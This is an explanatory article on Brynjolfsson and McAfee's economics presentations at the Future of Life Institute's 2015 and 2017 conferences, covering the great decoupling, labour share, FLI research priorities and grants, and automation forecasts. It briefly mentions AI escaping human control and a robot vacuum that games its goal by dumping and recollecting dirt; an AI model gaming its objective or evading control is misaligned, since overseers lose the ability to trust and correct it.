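# Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and the Economics of AI at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 and 2017 Conferences

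## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the economists' case

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee study how digital technology changes business, jobs and incomes. They founded the Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), a research group on these questions, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 2015 and January 2017 they spoke at conferences organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), where AI researchers also discussed whether very capable machines might one day escape human control. FLI is a think tank, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale catastrophe.

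AI risk here means the risk that very capable AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The extreme case involves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, spoke at the first conference. Losing a job to a machine is a different kind of harm, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still replace workers and push down wages.

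Brynjolfsson directed the IDE at the time and was a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, while McAfee was a principal research scientist at MIT, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). They first made their argument in a short 2011 book, *Race Against the Machine*, and expanded it in *The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014). They wrote that steam engines had freed people from the limits of muscle and that computers were starting to do the same for mental work. They concluded that digital technology had reached an inflection point and that its effects would be profoundly beneficial, but also that it would leave behind some people, "perhaps even a lot of people". They called the benefits the bounty, meaning more volume, variety and quality in what people can consume, at lower cost. They called the widening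 gap between people in income, wealth and mobility the spread. They expected the spread to grow "unless we intervene", so the book argues for policy as well as making a forecast.

### The meeting in San Juan

The first conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its goal, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to identify research that could "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". An open letter and a list of research priorities accompanied the conference. Brynjolfsson was the only economist on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. Most of the others were AI researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

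Economics got as much time in the programme as the other themes. On the first morning, Ryan Calo gave an overview talk on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future of AI. That afternoon, a three-hour session called "Optimizing the economic impact of AI" covered what people could do now to gain the economic benefits while limiting the side-effects on the labour market. The speakers included McAfee, James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, a business research group, and Michael Osborne of Oxford. The programme lists four panellists: Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Scott Phoenix of the AI company Vicarious, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The next afternoon, Bostrom and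 Elon Musk were among the speakers at a session on an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

FLI kept the media out and promised that nobody's talks or statements would circulate without their permission. It called this Chatham House Rules, though the usual rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. FLI also restricted reporting at the 2017 Asilomar meeting. The public record therefore consists mostly of programmes, biographies and slides that speakers agreed to release. The slides are decent evidence of what speakers meant to argue, but not of how the audience responded. Almost no record survives of the panel discussions, where an economist and a superintelligence researcher might have disagreed openly, so gaps in the surviving material are weak evidence either way.

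### Brynjolfsson's slides

Brynjolfsson (2015) wrote in *AI and Economics* that changing the world takes a power system to move or transform things and a control system to decide where and how. The Industrial Revolution supplied physical power, but people still had to make the decisions, so the new engines were "mostly a complement to humans". A machine complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, as a mechanical digger does for its operator, and substitutes for them when it does the work in their place. Computers supply mental power, so they move into the control system, which engines had left to people. Brynjolfsson's slide presented their effect on workers as an open question: "Complement or substitute?"

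Brynjolfsson's next slides gave a reason to worry about the answer. He listed three abilities that experts had considered uniquely human in 2004: moving about with fine motor control, using language, and solving unstructured problems. He then showed machines that were making inroads on the list about a decade later, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri and software that wrote news stories. One chart showed a computer's accuracy at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* from December 2006 to November 2010, with the human champions plotted for comparison.

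Brynjolfsson then turned to the economy, starting with the bounty. The slide after that heading gives the figure "$300 billion per year" without explaining what it measures, and the reporting rule makes such gaps hard for later readers to fill. Brynjolfsson next discussed the great decoupling, a term explained a year earlier at Davos in an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *The Great Decoupling*. It means that productivity kept growing steeply while median income and employment stagnated. Technologists tended to look only at the first trend and economists only at the second, and Brynjolfsson thought both groups were right about their facts. On the slide headed "The Hard Truth", Brynjolfsson concluded that digital progress raises total income, but that no law of economics guarantees a gain for everyone, "or even most people".

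Brynjolfsson named three sets of winners and losers: high-skilled workers versus low- and mid-skilled ones, capital versus labour, and superstars versus everyone else. Economists call the common mechanism biased technical change, meaning progress that raises some incomes relative to others rather than all in the same proportion. The term is missing from the Puerto Rico slides. Six weeks later, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) used it to label the skills comparison in a nearly identical deck, *The Future of Work in the Machine Age*, and at Asilomar Brynjolfsson (2017) presented it as the key concept.

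Skill-biased technology shifts demand from less skilled workers to more skilled ones. Accounting software, for example, replaces clerks and makes analysts more productive, so firms want fewer clerks and more analysts. If schools and universities don't train analysts fast enough, the pay gap between the two groups widens.

Capital bias is less obvious, because cheaper machines do not automatically raise their owners' income. Suppose the cost of using a machine halves while wages stay the same. If firms respond by using exactly twice as many machines per worker, the ratio of spending on machines to spending on labour does not change. The labour share, which is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, falls only if firms use more than twice as many. So the result depends on how easily machines can replace people, which brings back the question on the first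 slide. An IDE research brief describes a force that pushes the other way. In *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argued that as automation raises productivity more than wages, human labour becomes relatively cheap, which gives firms a reason to invent new tasks for it. They saw no guarantee that this force would be strong enough.

Superstar effects arise because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so the best program can serve a whole market and the second best may earn very little. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) gives the example of tax software, whose creator might earn millions or billions of dollars while countless accountants lose work.

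An invented example shows how a growing economy can leave most people behind. Output rises from 100 to 110 while the labour share falls from 65% to 60%. Labour income goes from 65 to 66 and capital income from 35 to 44. Workers as a group are better off, but they have received 1 of the 10 extra units. Now add some skill bias, and let the income of the high-skilled workers rise by 3. Everyone else who lives on wages must then be 2 worse off than before, in an economy that has grown by a tenth. (For labour income as a whole to shrink, the share would have to drop below about 59%.)

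### McAfee's "wicked flip"

McAfee, in *A Wicked Flip?*, began much further back, with a chart of real wages and population in England from the 1280s to the 1860s. For much of that time the two moved in opposite directions, but with industrialisation they eventually rose together. The title seems to raise the question of whether technology, after benefiting workers for so long, is about to start harming them, although McAfee never explains the flip in his slides. He then quoted John Maynard Keynes, who had warned in 1930 of "technological unemployment", job loss that occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

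McAfee then charted four American series together from 1947 to 2012: labour productivity, output per person, private employment and median family income. To argue that technology was behind the gap between them, he quoted two papers from 2013. In the first, the economists David Autor and David Dorn found that computers substitute for workers who do routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive production work, because those tasks follow precise procedures. They also checked rival explanations, including offshoring, deindustrialisation and low-skill immigration, and none appeared central to their findings. In the second, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman documented a fall in labour's share of income since the early 1980s in the large majority of countries and industries. They argued that a fall in the price of investment goods, often attributed to information technology, had led firms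 to shift from labour towards capital. The worldwide pattern mattered to McAfee's case because a purely American cause could hardly explain it.

The first of these supports less than McAfee's use of it suggests. Autor and Dorn were explaining polarisation, the loss of middling jobs relative to those at the top and bottom. Autor had told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that this "is very different from saying technology is affecting the total number of jobs". Polarisation can lend some support to the median-income line on McAfee's chart, but very little to the employment line.

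McAfee's remedy was the "Econ 101 playbook", five policies that an introductory economics course would recommend: education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, immigration and original research. He concluded that without intervention, AI advances seemed likely to increase the decoupling, and that the playbook was clear but governments were not following it. On education, the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz credited the spread of secondary schooling with helping the United States prosper in the early 1900s, when farm jobs were vanishing.

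Most of the five policies, however, work by making the economy grow, and the decoupling means that growth has stopped reaching the typical worker. Education might narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled pay, but none of the policies deals directly with the split of income between capital and labour. The 2014 book went further and considered a basic income and a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. Spencer (2017), in *Work in and beyond the Second Machine Age*, argued that even this missed the main issue, which is employers' power to choose which technologies to develop and how to use them, for instance to monitor warehouse staff or to hire piecemeal online labour below the minimum wage. Spencer also objected that Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised workers to get an education but offered nothing on organising. Spencer's argument relies on a Marxian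 theory of profit that most economists reject, but the point about bargaining power doesn't need that theory and comes up again among the rival explanations below.

### Does the great decoupling hold up?

The claim covers jobs, pay, the labour share and a cause, and some of these parts have held up better than others. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had made the claim most boldly in December 2012, in an opinion article still available as The Christian Science Monitor's *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*. They granted that tax, policy and globalisation mattered but stressed technology, and they predicted that the decoupling would accelerate and was "not going to reverse course".

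The economists' case is weakest on jobs. One early reply, the Breakthrough Institute's *It’s Not About the Machines*, objected that labour productivity is a poor measure of technology. Output per hour also rises when firms invest in more buildings, or when a recession puts the least skilled out of work first. Total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra capital and labour cannot account for, is closer to what the founders meant. By that measure, productivity and employment grew at the same rate for about three decades after 1947, and then employment grew faster, the reverse of what the founders described.

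Autor doubted that productivity had been rising robustly, and later figures tend to support him. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average American productivity growth at 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947. Accelerating technology is hard to blame for weak hiring when so little of the acceleration showed up in output per hour. The job shortage also ended. In 2026 Jared Bernstein, whose phrase "jaws of the snake" the founders had borrowed for the gap between productivity and jobs, wrote as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that labour's share was falling during a period of low unemployment.

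The best-known objection on pay concerns price indices. Economists usually adjust wages for consumer prices, but they adjust productivity for the prices of everything businesses produce. If consumer prices rise half a percentage point faster each year, a gap of about 15% opens between pay and productivity over 28 years, even if workers keep the same share of output. ITIF (2017), a technology-policy think tank, cited a government analysis of 183 industries from 1987 to 2015 and argued that wages and productivity had moved mostly in tandem once both were adjusted for output prices. This is a fair point about what employers can afford to pay. But what a wage will buy depends on consumer prices, and no choice of index explains why median pay has lagged behind average pay. EPI, the Economic Policy Institute, estimated that productivity had grown 73% since 1973 while a typical worker's pay had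 grown about 12%, and it found the same overall picture with other indices.

The labour share avoids this problem because it divides one sum in current dollars by another. But it is hard to measure for the self-employed, whose income mixes wages with a return on what they own. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* reports an estimate by the economists Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin that a third of the apparent American decline came from the way statisticians split this income. Conversable Economist (2024) put the share at about 57% in recent years, down from an earlier 64%. Removing a third of that drop still leaves a decline of nearly five percentage points.

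The share has fallen further since then. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that it averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% from the start of 2020. Fortune (2026) gave 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, another record low. Over the preceding year, productivity had risen 2.1% and real hourly pay 1.0%. The bureau revises these figures often (in September it had put the second quarter at 52.8%), so the last decimal is unreliable, but the downward direction is clear. The decline was less steady than the founders predicted. According to Grossman and Oberfield, the share recovered slightly between 2013 and 2020 before falling again.

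In *Productivity and Pay*, Stansbury and Summers (2017) tested whether technology causes the gap between pay and productivity. If it does, they reasoned, the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster, but they found no substantial evidence of this. They estimated that from 1973 to 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point more growth in median pay. They concluded that productivity growth still raises wages and that something else has been holding them down. This is probably the most damaging result for the founders' account, though the test could miss a technology that moves income from workers to owners without adding much to productivity.

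Many other causes have been proposed for the fall in the labour share. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, considered rising markups, industrial concentration and globalisation as well as technology, while the passage McAfee had quoted in San Juan mentioned only cheaper investment goods. News reports of the 2026 record, such as the one in GDN Online, also cite weaker trade unions. Grossman and Oberfield reviewed the research and found that the proposed causes, added together, would explain the decline many times over, so at least some of the estimates must be too large. The timing also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on computers. Personal computers spread through American offices in the 1980s and 1990s, but the average labour share fell by less than a point between those two decades.

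It is even harder to tell whether AI has begun to matter. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) placed the August record "amid the AI boom", while Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, wrote that workers reached it before the boom had even begun. In Liberty Street Economics (2026), economists at the New York Fed compared the fall since the pandemic with earlier episodes. They found that the share's response to the business cycle and the effect of shifts in activity within the economy both looked similar to the past. If AI were already the main cause, the pattern might look less familiar, so for now the record low is better evidence for the decoupling the founders saw in 2012 than for McAfee's forecast that AI would increase it.

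## Economics in the 2015 research priorities document

Brynjolfsson and McAfee presented their slides at a closed meeting. The research priorities document shows how much of that material AI researchers were willing to publish under their own names. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, drafted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) with input from people at the conference. FLI's open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, cited it for examples of the research the letter called for. AI Magazine printed the text at the end of 2015, and the authors posted it on the preprint server arXiv in February 2016.

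Brynjolfsson was not an author, but the authors thanked him for feedback, along with 17 other named people, including Manyika and Osborne, who both spoke at the economics session. McAfee is not on that list, although the authors cite the book he wrote with Brynjolfsson. Because "feedback" could mean anything from a minor correction to a whole paragraph, the citations are a better guide to Brynjolfsson's influence than the acknowledgements.

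The earliest version still available, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is dated 23 January, less than three weeks after the conference. Its economics section is almost word for word the same as the published one. The published version changes "creatives" to "the creative professions", and AI that predicts "agent actions" to AI that predicts human and market behaviour. It revises the passage on autonomous weapons more heavily, adding one question about oppressors and terrorists and another about how responsibility could stay with specific people. The economists must therefore have made any contributions by late January.

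### The four economic questions

Russell and his co-authors wrote that AI was clearly affecting the economy, but that people disagreed about how, and about how to separate its effects from those of other information technology. They thought research could help to maximise the gains while limiting harms such as inequality and unemployment, and they gave four examples of what to study.

The document's first economic research topic was labour market forecasting. This covered when and in what order machines would take over various jobs, and how that would affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and different kinds of information workers. The document cited a 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford for the order of automation, *The Second Machine Age* for the claim that AI would greatly increase total wealth, and a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* article by Brynjolfsson,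 McAfee and the economist Michael Spence for the worry that automation would push incomes "further towards a power law". It added that the resulting gaps might follow lines of race, class and gender.

A power law is the mathematical form of the superstar effect from Brynjolfsson's slides, in which a few people at the top receive a large part of the total. The exponent determines how large that part is. With an exponent of 2, the top 1% receive 10% of all income. With an exponent of 1.5, they receive about 22%.

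The second example, other market disruptions, covers markets other than the job market. AI that learns to predict how people and markets behave might disrupt finance, insurance and many consumer markets. Russell and his co-authors suggested looking for markets that are both very complex and very rewarding to those who can handle the complexity, citing a 2013 McKinsey Global Institute report by Manyika and colleagues.

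Only the third, policy for managing adverse effects, names Brynjolfsson and McAfee, for their proposals to encourage labour-intensive sectors and to use AI-generated wealth to support people without enough work. It then raises questions about the pros and cons of education reform, apprenticeships, labour-intensive infrastructure projects, and changes to the minimum wage, taxes and the safety net, citing the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser. This list is broader than McAfee's playbook in San Juan, which left out taxes and transfers.

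The document also asked what makes people flourish when they don't need to work, and gave aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar as examples of such people. It distinguished unemployment from leisure and cited research linking unemployment to unhappiness and isolation. It asked which policies and norms could break that link, and whether a basic income would help.

According to the document's last point on economics, real GDP per person might fail to capture the benefits and harms of a heavily automated economy, which would make it a poor guide for policy. The document attributes this point to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee had a chapter on the same problem in their book. Their influence is clearest on income distribution and policy, while the document cites other people for the job forecast, the vulnerable markets and the case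 for better measures.

FLI issued a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which also thanks Brynjolfsson. Some of its questions are more specific. It asks whether anything about current AI is different enough to break the centuries-old record of displaced workers finding new jobs, and whether anyone could foresee the automation of an industry 20 years ahead or only six months. It also asks what produces winner-take-all markets in software and whether existing antitrust law can cope with them.

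### Economics stops at the short term

Economics comes first among the short-term priorities, ahead of law and ethics and of computer science. The long-term priorities have no economics section at all. They keep only the four headings of the computer science part:

- **Verification** asks whether a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity** asks whether the specification was the right one. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could keep dumping the same dirt and collecting it again.
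- **Security** concerns tampering by outsiders and, in the long term, the containment of the system itself.
- **Control** concerns people's ability to correct or stop a system once it is running.

This is odd, because the long-term part is about systems that "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". An employer with access to such a system would have much less reason to pay for human thinking, so economic questions should matter more in the part that leaves them out. If wages shrank to a twentieth of national income, people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned. A system could be verified, valid, secure and controllable without settling who would own the machines, how people with nothing but their labour to sell would get an income, or what would happen to countries that had no AI companies to tax.

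In the authors' defence, they described the long-term work as an addition to the short-term priorities, so the economic questions didn't lapse, and they warned that their lists of examples were far from exhaustive. The passage on Qatar is already about life without work, so the gap is one of grouping and emphasis more than outright neglect. But the grouping is hard to square with their own argument for long-term research, which was that a modest investment makes sense if the chance of success in building such systems is merely non-negligible, just as people insure a house that probably won't burn down. The same argument supports research on incomes equally well.

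### What FLI paid for

The document became the basis for a grant programme funded by Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), listed three example topics in economics: labour market forecasting, labour market policy, and how a low-employment society can flourish. FLI expected very roughly 15% of the money to go to law, ethics and economics together, and 50% to computer science. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time.

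The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 awards totalling about $6.7 million. Two were directly about work and incomes. Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to study the "Optimal Transition to the AI Economy", and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. Together they received about 2% of the total. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study threats from AI to the financial system, which matches the priorities document's item on market disruptions. Including his award raises the share to about 5%. This excludes $200,000 for David Parkes of Harvard, whose project applied economic theory to the behaviour of AI systems. By comparison, Bostrom's research centre received $1.5 million.

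These shares are weak evidence of how much FLI valued economics. FLI said in the call that it wanted to fund research that conventional funders would neglect, and a good labour economist could apply to the National Science Foundation. The number and quality of the economics applications would also have affected the shares, and FLI has not published either.

Webb's project came closest to addressing the question missing from the long-term priorities. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, explained that as machines run more of the economy, less skilled people may need more redistribution, but higher taxes on the people who are still productive may discourage the effort that progress depends on. Suppose every person without work receives 40% of the average wage, paid for by a tax on wages alone. The tax rate is about 2% when 5% of people are out of work, 40% when half are, and 60% when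 60% are. The rate rises so steeply because the tax falls only on a shrinking group of workers. Taxing the owners of the machines would ease the burden on workers, though it might also discourage people from building machines.

Robin Hanson, who had been on the economics panel in San Juan, asked FLI for funding on 17 May 2015. He proposed to spend three years studying a scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools and no single actor dominates. He would collect existing models of what software costs and how productive it is, apply them to AI, and forecast the social consequences during and after the transition. The research priorities document lacked this kind of long-term economics. Hanson warned that if FLI declined, most likely nobody would fund the work for a while.

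FLI's list of awards does not include him, but the warning proved too pessimistic, because Open Philanthropy later funded the same project. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* for the project lists Open Philanthropy as the sponsor and requests $264,525 over three years from May 2016. FLI returned to the subject much later, recommending $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI (*University of Virginia*, 2025).

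Brynjolfsson is not among the 2015 grant recipients either. He led a separate open letter that year on the digital economy and rising inequality. FLI counted over 1,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

### Forecasting jobs

The Frey and Osborne forecast that Russell and his co-authors cited covered 702 American occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged whether 70 of these could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using official descriptions of how much each job depends on manipulating objects, creativity and social skill, which were hard for machines. The model gave every occupation a probability of automation, and jobs above 70% made up 47% of American employment. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two".

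The 47% figure was an estimate of what would become technically possible, but many readers took it for a forecast of unemployment. It also treated each occupation as a single block, which is a problem because workers in the same occupation often do very different tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. The gap between the two figures shows how much such estimates depend on method.

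Brynjolfsson later co-wrote a paper on why this kind of forecasting is difficult, *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor* (Frank, Autor et al., 2019). It attributes the difficulty to poor data about what workers do and a lack of tested models of how machines replace some skills and complement others. It recommends preparing for surprises as well as trying to predict.

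In August 2025, Brynjolfsson published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. He had by then moved to Stanford, where he directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The paper uses monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll software firm. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compares age groups before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

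Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, a figure revised to 16% in a version released that November. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of young software developers was down nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and were largely absent where they use it to assist their own work. This is about as direct an answer as anyone has given to the "complement or substitute" question on Brynjolfsson's 2015 slide. Pay barely changed, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people.

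The 13% figure already allows for the possibility that exposed workers happened to be at struggling firms, because Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm in the same month. This method can't remove the effect of a shock that hits young people in exposed jobs specifically. Critics have suggested that there was such a shock, since technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply from early 2022, and companies that want to cut back usually stop recruiting juniors first. The decline also began when few firms were using AI for much. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied that the pattern survives when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. I think that answers the objection about pandemic hiring in technology fairly well, but the objection about timing less well.

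Other researchers looked at broader data and found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had shown no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. These results can be largely reconciled with a 16% fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. If those workers hold 2% of all jobs, the fall removes about 0.3% of employment, which would be very hard to see in national totals. Such a fall is also compatible with the low overall unemployment of 2026. But all these data end in 2025 or earlier, and a pattern confined to one age group could spread or fade.

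### Counting free goods

GDP values most things at the price people pay, so a free map or search engine adds almost nothing to it directly, however useful it is. In 2019, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three other economists proposed a supplementary measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds an estimate of what free and new goods are worth to the people who use them.

To get that estimate, the researchers offer people money to give something up, such as Facebook for a month, and enforce the deal for a few participants chosen at random so that everyone has a reason to answer honestly. By varying the offer, they can work out the value to a typical user. In one experiment, the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues calculated that counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to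 American growth since 2004. That is a lot for one product when productivity was growing at only about 1.5% a year.

The price someone demands for quitting a service may partly measure habit, a weakness in the method that matters particularly for social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that they became slightly happier and used it less afterwards. Russell and his co-authors had asked for measures of the "benefits and detriments" of an automated economy, and GDP-B is much better at measuring the benefits. It also measures the bounty more than the spread, since the total value of free goods can rise without helping a laid-off worker pay the rent.

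## The 2017 Asilomar conference

In January 2017 FLI brought its grant recipients to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, for a two-day workshop on their projects. A larger conference, Beneficial AI 2017, followed from 5 to 8 January. The programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), published for FLI, lists a scientific organising committee of seven, on which Brynjolfsson was the only economist.

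On Friday morning, after a welcome from Tegmark, Brynjolfsson gave the first of five talks on progress since the Puerto Rico conference. The other speakers were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Viktoriya Krakovna and Stuart Russell and the law professor Ryan Calo. Like Brynjolfsson's slides, that afternoon's three-hour session took its title from the question of how to grow prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose". The roboticist Daniela Rus spoke first, then joined Andrew Ng of Baidu, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Moshe Vardi on a panel about how AI automates and augments work. McAfee sat on a later panel about the implications for the economy and society, with the Columbia economist Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. The afternoon ended with a talk by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on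 what makes people happy. A session on Saturday, also three hours long, covered superintelligence.

### Workers and horses

Brynjolfsson began *AI and the Economy* (2017) with a claim by Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, that the human worker "will go the way of the horse". He then asked "Why not?" and gave five answers, each little more than a heading and a quotation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had set out the fuller reasoning in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2015.

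They explained there why the comparison with horses is uncomfortable. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways took over some of their work. Then cars and tractors arrived, and by 1960 only about three million horses were left. Someone in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of growth and dismissed as a fallacy any worry that machines would replace horses.

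Even if people have wrongly predicted the end of work for hundreds of years, the prediction could still be right about AI. Brynjolfsson quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in 2016 that the world had more jobs than ever. But population growth alone could produce that result, and someone in 1900 could have made the same argument about horses. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who attended, retold a more useful version of the horse story, which he heard from an economist there, in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. The number of horses rose after the stirrup made them more efficient and again after the railway replaced them on long journeys, but the car reduced it. So history is reassuring only if AI turns out to be more like the stirrup than the car, and counting past inventions can't settle that.

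The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. Brynjolfsson quoted a 1987 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which explained that machines lower costs, so prices fall, customers buy more, and firms need workers to make the extra goods. The size of the effect depends on how much more customers buy. If a machine halves the labour needed for each item, an industry keeps all its jobs only if sales double. If sales rise by half, a quarter of the jobs disappear. Customers may spend what they save on other things and create jobs there, but only as long as producing more takes more people. For example, Americans' demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but created almost no work for horses.

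The five answers include unlimited human wants, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee had called that argument "incorrect" two years earlier. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that human desires are countless, and later economists concluded that there would always be work in satisfying them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee objected in their 2015 article that automated mines, farms and factories could satisfy growing wants with hardly any workers. They thought the kind of want mattered more than the number. People go to a bar partly for the hospitality, and they want a human coach or teacher. Brynjolfsson and McAfee considered this the strongest reason why human labour would not vanish soon, and it distinguishes workers from horses, which few people hired for their company. They also admitted that there might not be enough of this work in the long run. Its pay would depend on what customers could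 afford, and many of those customers also live on wages.

To support the answer about essential human skills, Brynjolfsson quoted James Bessen of Boston University, who observed that the United States had more bank tellers, sales clerks, receptionists and secretaries in 2009 than in 1999. Bessen attributed this to demand, so the quotation better fits the lump-of-labour answer. The article has better examples of human skills. No robot in 2015 could sort a bowl of coins as well as a child or clear a table as well as a busboy, and people had far more common sense than computers and were better at coming up with useful ideas. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee were confident of this only for the next decade or so, which ended in 2025.

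The last answer is that people can change the rules. Brynjolfsson quoted the 2015 article's line that "humans can revolt". Short of revolt, people can own capital, which horses can't, and they can vote. Alaskans voted two to one for a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagined a similar "robot dividend". The other answers are reasons to expect that people will still have work, while this one is about how they could live without it. But the Alaskan dividend came to only $157 a month, and the article cites an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. Workers also have some of their political power because employers need them, so they would have less of it just when they needed it most. And the answer depends on people still making the rules, which the researchers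 worried about superintelligence did not take for granted.

None of this refutes Leontief about the long run, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee didn't think it did. They called it "more than a bit blithe" to assume that human labour would always be the most important factor of production. They disagreed with him mostly about the next decade or so. In a blog post from around the time of the conference, Brynjolfsson wrote that the challenge was "a world with rapidly changing work", not a world without work.

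### What had changed since 2015

Brynjolfsson titled one slide "From Lonely Voices to a Growing Chorus". When he spoke in San Juan, few economists had shared his concern. By 2017 he could quote Angus Deaton, a Nobel laureate who thought robots were a far greater threat than globalisation, and Lawrence Katz, who thought automation had mattered much more than globalisation over the long haul. The White House had published two reports on AI, and the American Economic Association was holding a session on the subject that weekend. Concern had spread much further by July 2026, when "We Must Act Now", a statement that Brynjolfsson helped to organise, appeared with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

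The slide also included a less intuitive warning from Sachs, who gave a talk as well. He and his colleagues had built a model in which smart machines can bring "long-term misery for all" unless governments redistribute from winners to losers. In the model, the harm spreads beyond the workers whom machines replace because young workers save out of their wages. If machines push wages down, each generation saves less and leaves the economy with less capital.

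The most striking number on the slide came from a 2016 draft by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that each additional industrial robot eliminated about seven jobs. They measured the exposure to robots of each American commuting zone (an area within which people live and work), based on the advance of robotics in each industry and local employment in those industries. They compared jobs and wages in more and less exposed zones. Before 1990, the most exposed zones had followed similar trends to the others, which makes it less likely that the method simply picked out places already in decline.

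Acemoglu and Restrepo revised the estimates in their working paper *Robots and Jobs* (2017), two months after the conference, and again in the journal version (2020). The local figures for 2020 come from a summary by MIT Sloan.

| Version | Jobs lost per robot | Fall in wages from one more robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft quoted at Asilomar | about 7 | 1.2% to 1.6% |
| Working paper, March 2017 | 5.6 locally | 0.25% to 0.5% |
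| Published paper, 2020 | about 6 locally, about 3 nationally | about 0.77% locally, 0.42% nationally |

The national job figure follows from the paper's estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. If six people in ten have jobs, that is about three jobs per robot. The national effect is smaller than the local one because a comparison between areas leaves out gains that spread to other areas. For instance, a robot in a car plant may eliminate local jobs, but it makes cars cheaper for buyers elsewhere, who then have more to spend.

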